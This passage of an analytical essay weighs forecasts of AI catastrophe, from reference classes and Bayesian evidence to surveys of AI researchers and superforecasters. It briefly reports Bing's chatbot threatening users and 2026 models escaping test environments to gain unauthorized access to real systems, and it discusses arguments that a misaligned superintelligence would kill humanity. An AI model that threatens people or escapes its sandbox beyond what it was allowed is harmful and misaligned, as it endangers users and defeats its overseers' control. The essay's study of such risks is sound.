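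Alexander also shows how easily people can get the answer they want by choosing the reference class. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the risk looks close to 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one disappeared each time, so the risk looks close to 100%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about reference classes, and it also means that forecasters can't treat a low historical rate as the safe default.

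Alexander goes too far, though, when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Someone with seven outcome categories can't give 50% to each. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a similar mistake. A man who knows nothing about the Yellowstone supervolcano gives it a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years because anything lower would feel overconfident. His figure is about 700 times the best scientific estimate, which is about 0.007%.

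A reader therefore shouldn't assume that forecasters err in a particular direction. Scholars disagree even about national security officials, who assess dangers professionally. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) describes one camp that finds these officials overconfident and another that thinks their profession makes them too timid by discouraging analytic risks.

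### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who cites a high risk to justify a restriction must defend the estimate, including against the suspicion that it is too high. They suspect this because worried people are more likely to join the AI safety and forecasting communities, where they mostly meet others who share the worry. They accept that other biases might push estimates down, but leave these out of the essay because nobody is using low estimates to restrict anyone.

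In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss an extinction risk. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case because jailing an innocent person is terrible. Emergency rooms do the reverse with chest pain, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price thinks the case for dismissing it must be exceptionally strong.

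Price thinks people still have to judge a risk when they lack good statistics. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while NASA engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Nobody could run thousands of test launches to see who was right. The night before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, and managers overruled them. Either decision, to launch or to wait, implied a view of the risk.

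Both arguments assume that the standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind the harm from a needless restriction, and Price the harm from a missed catastrophe. Which harm is greater depends on the policy. We can repeat the earlier licensing calculation for a milder policy and a harsher one, again using invented figures and valuing catastrophe at 0.

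| Policy | Loss of value if no catastrophe happens | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Licensing | 2% | 50% | 3.9% |
| Long ban on advanced AI | 30% | 90% | 32% |

On these figures, supporters of the ban have to show that the risk is about one in three, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand a lot of evidence for that. But opponents of the reporting rule have to show that the risk is below one in a thousand, and they can't do that by saying that nobody knows what the risk is.

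Casper and colleagues add that a high standard of proof can keep people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. If a government refuses to require such reports until it has evidence of danger, much of the evidence will stay inside the companies. Casper and colleagues therefore list 15 regulatory goals meant mainly to produce evidence.

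Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal. In the Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they consider an intervention more extraordinary if a milder one would work, if it restricts companies that didn't cause the harm themselves, or if it bypasses normal government processes. A reporting rule passed by a legislature would be relatively ordinary by those criteria.

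The 2024 essay doesn't always apply its standard to its own claims. One reader asked how anyone could know that restrictions were "likely to increase x-risk" if forecasts of that risk were so unreliable. The claim is itself a forecast about extinction, and it could persuade a government to drop a precaution, so it needs the same kind of support as any other forecast of that risk.

### Can a record expose exaggeration?

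Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about rare events with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

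Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting a habit of exaggerating small risks would take about a hundred million forecasts with the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect such a habit.

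Those figures assume that F and G forecast *different* events. Scores vary a great deal with how predictable the questions are, and this luck is much larger than F's tiny advantage. But if a tournament gives both forecasters the same questions, they give identical answers to the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels out.

The result for identical questions is easy to derive. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01, and *p* the true probability of an event. When *p* is below ε, F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is:

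*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)]

Averaged over all questions, including those where F and G agree, the first term is about −ε²/4 and the second is about ε²/2. F's average advantage per question is therefore about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of F's advantage on a single question is also about ε²/4, so the standard deviation is about ε/2, or 0.005. Nearly all of this variance comes from the rare events that do happen.

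Over *N* questions, F's average lead grows in proportion to *N*, but the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of *N*. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average lead must be 1.645 standard deviations:

*N* ≈ (1.645 × 0.005 ÷ 0.000025)² ≈ 110,000

That is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the standard deviation is ε²/√3, which gives about 80,000 questions instead of a trillion.

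Only about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and only those matter. An organizer who could pick out such questions in advance would need about 1,100. The calculation is rough because it assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve, but the lead depends heavily on the few rare events that happen, probably five or six. Counting those events more exactly raises the number of questions needed from 110,000 to around 140,000.

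A simpler test needs even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high, because if it were right, the chance of that result would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). This test can therefore detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks when there are many of them to forecast, such as coups or bank failures in particular countries.

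Forecasters still can't build such a record on long-run catastrophes. The question of whether humans will be extinct in 2100 resolves only once, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster who does well on 1,100 questions about coups and bank failures has shown they can handle small probabilities, but may still have no idea how a superintelligence would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about extinction, although their arithmetic doesn't support their conclusion about rare events in general.

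They also argue that the scoring rules encourage exaggeration. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so, they say, a forecaster with a range of estimates has reason to report the higher end. But that forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range, which is also the right probability to hold.

### How much evidence a confident claim needs

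Without a track record to rely on, a reader can still work out how strong the evidence for a claim would have to be. The easiest way is to convert the probabilities to odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To move from 10% to 95%, the multiplier has to be:

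(19 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 ÷ 9) = 171

The same method works in the other direction.

| Someone who starts at 10% and ends at | needs evidence that is |
|---|---|
| 99% | 891 times likelier if the claim is true |
| 95% | 171 times likelier if the claim is true |
| 50% | 9 times likelier if the claim is true |
| 1% | 11 times likelier if the claim is false |
| 0.1% | 111 times likelier if the claim is false |
| One in a million | about 111,000 times likelier if the claim is false |

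Most news about AI is much weaker evidence than this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Such escapes are more likely in a world where AI will eventually kill everyone, but they could easily happen in a world where companies learn from them and fix the problem. If the escapes were twice as likely in the first world, they would raise a 10% estimate of extinction to 18%.

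Reassuring evidence can be weak too. *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before its last launch. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers thought, there was a 91% chance that all nine flights would be safe, so the safe flights were very weak evidence against their estimate.

Four independent findings, each about 3.6 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, would together supply the factor of 171. But arguments often share a premise. If four arguments all assume that an AI will pursue fixed goals regardless of the consequences, and that assumption is false, they provide little more support together than one would alone.

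### The chance that the argument is wrong

A confident number usually comes from an argument, and the number holds only if the argument does. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for this:

P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event if flawed)

Suppose an argument gives catastrophe a 99% chance. A reader thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 20% without it. The reader's probability should then be:

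0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 91%

Even if the argument implied that catastrophe was certain, the reader could put the probability of catastrophe no higher than 92%. To reach 99%, the reader would have to be almost 99% sure that the argument contained no serious mistake.

The correction matters far more at the other end of the scale. If an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is:

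0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, about a hundred times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

Mistakes in careful risk assessments are common enough to take seriously. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999 physicists calculated that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by producing an exotic form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

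The Brookhaven argument contained a mistake. It treated Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The accelerator ran for five years before anyone noticed. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, but nobody could have known that when the accelerator was switched on.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider once spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure. The collider's safety study made a stronger case because it combined several arguments. Physicists expect any black holes the collider made to evaporate at once. Even if that theory is wrong, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes in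 dense stars, and dangerous ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Adding an independent second argument makes it much less likely that all the reasoning is wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that their method would not forbid every action that lacks a proof of safety. No argument proves that dropping a pencil is safe, but nobody can name a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as risky. The method does require an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which is always partly a guess. That estimate should be whatever the reader would have believed without the argument. Automatically choosing 5% would repeat the supervolcano mistake.

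### Separating probability from confidence

Someone who sees a poll of thousands of voters split evenly between two candidates might give each a 50% chance of winning. Someone who has never heard of the candidates might give the same probabilities, but the first forecast has far more *evidential confidence*, meaning that it is much better supported.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in a probability estimate into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information might change the estimate. To test whether these distinctions matter to people who make such decisions, they gave 223 national security professionals short descriptions of decisions such as a hostage rescue, varying the probability of success and each kind of confidence separately. All three kinds influenced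 how the professionals judged the decisions.

A probability estimate is less reliable the more it depends on what the forecaster believed before seeing the evidence. Suppose two people see the same evidence, which is 171 times likelier if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. The one who started at 10% is now at 95%, but the one who started at 0.1% is only at 15%. When two people still disagree after seeing the same strong evidence, their estimates depend heavily on their starting points, which neither can defend with data.

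In 2007 American intelligence analysts were almost sure that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons program, but they couldn't find the rest of the program. The CIA director reported this judgment to President Bush with "low confidence", and Bush decided not to bomb the site. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more.

President Obama had weaker odds in 2011, when he was deciding whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Obama spent months asking for better evidence. By spring the agency had run out of ways to get it, and the people in the compound might have left at any time, so he ordered the raid.

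The two cases suggest that the burden of proof should not always fall on the same side. A government can reasonably insist on more evidence if that evidence is on its way and waiting would do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly criticize estimates of extinction risk from AI because the evidence is weak and opinions vary widely. But they also say that little evidence could change anyone's mind. If that is true, a government gains little by waiting and has to decide with what it knows.

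The IPCC asks its authors to describe both the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. An AI forecast could do the same in one sentence: "We estimate 10%, but there is little direct evidence, experts disagree widely, and there is a good chance we will change the estimate in the next two years."

### Questions to ask of a confident claim

1. What exactly is supposed to happen, and by when?
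2. What probability did the forecaster start from, and why?
3. How much likelier is the evidence if the claim is true than if it is false?
4. How likely is the argument to be wrong, and what would the probability be then?
5. How far do informed people disagree, and what could soon change the estimate?
6. Which decisions depend on the answer, and how precise does it have to be for them?

### "Greater than 10% within the next decade"

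On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He added that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

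Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote that people at the company really believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and aren't clearly on track to have one.

This forecast is clearer than most statements of p(doom) because it names an event, the death of all humans, and a date, about September 2036. But it gives only a minimum, so the probability could be 11% or 60%, and Stanciuc reports no calculation behind it. Reaching 10% requires moderate evidence. Someone who started at 1% would need evidence 11 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and someone who started at 0.1% would need evidence 111 times more likely.

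The chance that the argument is mistaken makes little difference to an estimate of this size. Suppose Hubinger puts the risk at 12%, but his reasoning has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 2%. The overall estimate falls only to 9%.

He is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so that statement deserves more confidence than his 10% estimate. The estimate also depends on when superintelligence arrives, whether governments step in, and what a misaligned system would do, and his job gives him less of an advantage in judging those. Coxon's resignation shows he is sincere but adds little evidence about the probability, because people at the same companies have read the same research and talked to each other.

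Many people dismissed Hubinger's post because of its timing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some saw a public relations blunder and others a marketing trick, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. It also notes that prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton have given similar numbers for years. Price advises ignoring attacks on a person's motives unless they affect the credibility of the warning. A company might gain by making its product sound powerful, but it is hard to see how it would gain from a senior employee admitting that the company has no plan to control that product.

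Under the invented thresholds above, a risk of more than 10% would justify incident reporting and licensing. It wouldn't settle whether to impose the long ban, which needs a risk above 32%. Anyone who wants to cite Hubinger in favor of the ban would first have to ask him whether his estimate is above 32%.

### "Almost certain doom"

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if someone built it with anything like current methods. This claim doesn't include a date or a probability that someone will build it.

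To reach 99%, someone who starts with a 10% probability that Yudkowsky and Soares are right would need evidence that is 891 times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that starting point because they think most goals an AI could end up with would be fatal to humans. Someone who starts at 90% for that reason needs evidence that is only 11 times more likely. Much of the dispute is therefore about the starting point, and more examples of misbehaving AI may not resolve it.

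Their main weakness is that the argument may be wrong. It relies on a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals, and no one has been able to test that theory on a superintelligence. Being 99% sure of the conclusion requires being nearly as sure of the theory. They offer several reasons why an AI wouldn't spare people, but most of these assume that it would pursue its goals without restraint. Schwitzgebel's suggestion that people might build a humble superintelligence challenges that assumption, so the separate reasons protect less against error than the separate arguments about the collider did.

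Reducing 99% to 91% wouldn't change the case for the long ban, since both figures are far above 32%. The reduction matters more to people deciding what to do if superintelligence gets built anyway, because planning for a world in which humans survive would be useful in nine cases out of 100 instead of one.

### "Practically no risk"

People who dismiss the danger often give no number. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects AI companies to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future if they continue as they are. This may be reasonable for the next few years, but a reader can't tell whether it means a catastrophic risk of 1% or one in a million, or whether it still applies in 2060.

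Thorstad, a skeptic, did give a number. His answers to Carlsmith's chain came to one in five million. Narayanan and Kapoor should find this as hard to accept as a high estimate, since no better reference class or theory supports it. If there is a 1% chance that the chain is badly wrong or leaves out an important route, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is about one in 10,000, or 500 times Thorstad's figure.

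Lowering a probability from 10% to one in five million would take evidence more than 500,000 times likelier if the danger is unreal than if it is real. A skeptic would start much lower, perhaps because people have predicted the end of the world many times and it hasn't come. That is a respectable reason for a low starting point, but it relies on using those failed predictions as the reference class. Alexander's example of the vanished human species shows how much the starting probability depends on that choice.

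A skeptic rarely needs such an extreme number. Under the thresholds above, someone who puts the risk at 1% can oppose both licensing and the ban, and 1% is much easier to defend than one in five million. Only someone who also opposes incident reporting has to argue that the risk is below one in a thousand.

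## What surveys and forecasting records show

Since 2016, researchers have collected estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe from thousands of people. Group medians range from 0.38% to around 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagree about threats to humanity can persuade one another. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute rewarded both persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential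 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the medians and 95% intervals below.

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
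| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals show how much each median might change with a different sample of the same kind of people. They are wide because the groups were small. The AI experts' interval overlaps the superforecasters', so the eightfold gap between the two medians is uncertain.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. They had ample opportunity to read the other side's reasons, so a lack of information probably explains little of their disagreement.

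The gap between AI experts and superforecasters doesn't matter for some decisions. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, incident reporting is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and licensing is worthwhile if it is above 3.9%. If extinction were the only catastrophe, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster should both support the reporting rule and oppose licensing, because both their estimates fall between those thresholds.

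The lower figure is also less reassuring when compared with the risk tolerated for dams. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, converts 0.38% by 2100 to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and 3% to about 1 in 2,500. It puts the tolerated risk of failure for a single existing dam at 1 in 10,000 a year, about twice the lower figure, although a dam failure is a local disaster.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

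By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI's scores on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

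| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But all four probably resulted from the same surprise, which was how fast language models improved. If that surprise is counted only once, it favors the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four.

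Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may simply expect new technology to arrive quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture, so their results on AI may overstate their forecasting skill. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

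The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks it compared, so readers can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The superforecasters' misses on AI are a reason to doubt their view of how fast AI will improve, but their extinction estimate also depends on what very capable AI would do, which none of the 38 questions tested.

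Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would also predict human survival every year, and it would be correct in every year before an extinction.

Later forecasts have erred in the same direction on some measures of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. Sarma and colleagues report that, on another LEAP question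 from 2025, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. That result was 2.7 times as likely under an 81% forecast as under a 30% forecast, which is evidence for the higher forecast but doesn't show that 30% was unreasonable.

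Forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Correcting every AI forecast upward would have made the one about public concern less accurate.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The research project AI Impacts is the largest source of probability estimates for a wider range of outcomes. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (e.g. human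 extinction).

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took the survey, about 15% of those invited. Among all who answered this question, the median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues give the medians for all five outcomes by group.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
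| Academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 82.75% |
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| Studied in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 75% |

No row adds up to 100%, even though respondents were instructed to give answers that did, because each median is calculated separately for each outcome. If three people each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two, every median is 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%. Treating a row of these survey medians as a forecast leaves out a quarter of the probability, most of it from respondents with strong opinions. Averages don't have this problem, and the average for "extremely bad" was 9%, nearly twice the median.

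Among respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in all three rounds. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner. The average for an extremely bad outcome still fell from 14% to 9%, so expecting AI sooner evidently didn't make the typical researcher expect it to be worse.

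### Asking about extinction directly

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares these questions with the five-outcome question.

| What the researchers asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extremely bad impact, as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
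| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the result resembles the one from Istanbul, where analysts judged a diplomatic break more likely when the scenario included a Soviet invasion to explain it.

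The averages differ even more. The average was 16.2% for the broad question about extinction or disempowerment, against 9% for an extremely bad outcome in the five-way split. The five-way question should have produced the higher figure, because it is conditional on very capable AI existing and its worst category covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents probably gave lower answers because they also had to assign probability to four other outcomes.

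*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports a newer AI Impacts survey. The survey was run in December 2024, so its data are now two years old. According to Globaia, the median researcher's probability of catastrophe, with no time limit, doubled to 10%. This may reflect a small change of opinion, because people favor round numbers and the median therefore tends to jump from 5% to 10%. If the figure comes from the broad extinction question, the share of researchers answering 10% or more had to rise only from 47% to about 50%. If it comes from the five-way split, the share had to rise from 38%, which would be a much bigger shift.

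The survey doesn't clearly show whether thinking about the subject makes researchers worry more. On the direct questions, those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. On the five-way question, the published tables conflict. In one, 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, but in another their median is 5%, and both can't be true of the same people. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, because worry can also lead people to think about a subject.

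The largest effect of answer format appeared in the persuasion tournament's side study of the public. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when researchers gave them examples of low-probability events with their odds. AI researchers are more used to small numbers and may be less easily swayed, but format also affected AI Impacts' respondents on another question. When asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, they gave dates about 17 years away, but when asked for the probability by a given year, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

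### Safety leaders, a Harvard audience and working researchers

In February 2026, organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who let the organizers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and an average of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

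These are well-informed people, but most of them chose their careers because they already thought the risk was high. Someone who looked into the risk in 2020, put it at 0.1% and went to work on malaria would not have been among them. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then measured how many of the invitees held those ideas.

A public event can draw an even more worried crowd. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' broad question. Before the event, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The comparison can't separate the effect of the self-selected audience from the effects of the changed wording, the use of ranges instead of written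 numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

At the other extreme is a University College London survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries were asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

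Karanam presents this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it is a good one as a description of what researchers worry about. But 3.4% is a share of people, while the safety leaders' 25% is a probability. If every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of filling the internet with lies, all of them might name misinformation as their main worry. The UCL survey would then report 0% for existential risk, while AI Impacts would report a median of 5% from the same people.

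In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey's median estimate for the probability of extinction was 5%. These results are compatible, since people can worry about an event because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

The UCL figure also depends on how the coder categorized answers. The coder put 4.0% under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". Adding both would raise the total to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell under more than one heading. One example under alignment is a researcher who worries about high-stakes decisions made by AI that might not share our interests, which could refer to decisions that end civilization or to decisions about mortgage applications.

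*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. However, the interviews were about that subject, and a researcher can count many risks as "one of the most severe" but only one as the most worrying. Academics in the group were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, so the mix of employers probably affected the result too.

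### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

People who expect AI to improve slowly tend to give lower risk estimates, so a single estimate reflects both how fast they think AI will improve and how dangerous they think it is. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has started to separate the two. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked its experts for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

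| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow (a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster of this scale occurred.

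As with other conditional forecasts, the difference between the rows doesn't necessarily show how much a policy of slowing AI down would help, since worlds where AI advances rapidly may also have weaker governments or a fiercer race with China.

The superforecasters misjudged AI's speed, but these figures suggest that disagreement about speed is only part of their dispute with the AI experts. If their 0.38% estimate assumed slow progress throughout, and they considered a rapid world five times as dangerous, their estimate for that world would be 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. This calculation is rough because the fivefold ratio comes from different people and concerns a different kind of catastrophe.

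To get an overall risk, a forecaster also needs a probability for each speed. The first LEAP scenario question can't supply these because it collected expected shares of panelists, but the institute's study of economists asked for the probabilities themselves. The economists gave 39% to slow progress by 2030, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress lies somewhere between the slow and rapid figures, the total is:

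Lowest: 0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × 2% + 0.14 × 10% ≈ 3.1%

Highest: 0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × 10% + 0.14 × 10% ≈ 6.9%

This forecast combines economists' views of how fast AI will progress with the panel's views of its danger, so no one person holds it. Its range does include the 3.9% licensing threshold, and most of its width comes from the missing figure for moderate progress, the scenario the economists thought most likely.

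The weights may already need changing. In the first LEAP results, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that within nine months both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the speed. In June 2026 researchers at MIT published a study of 272 experts from 37 countries, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. LEAP's figure for the same year is 1% or less. But according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the MIT definition includes events that kill more than a million people, whereas LEAP's requires more than 800 million deaths.

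LEAP's own panel also gave high probabilities when the threshold for harm was far lower. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050.

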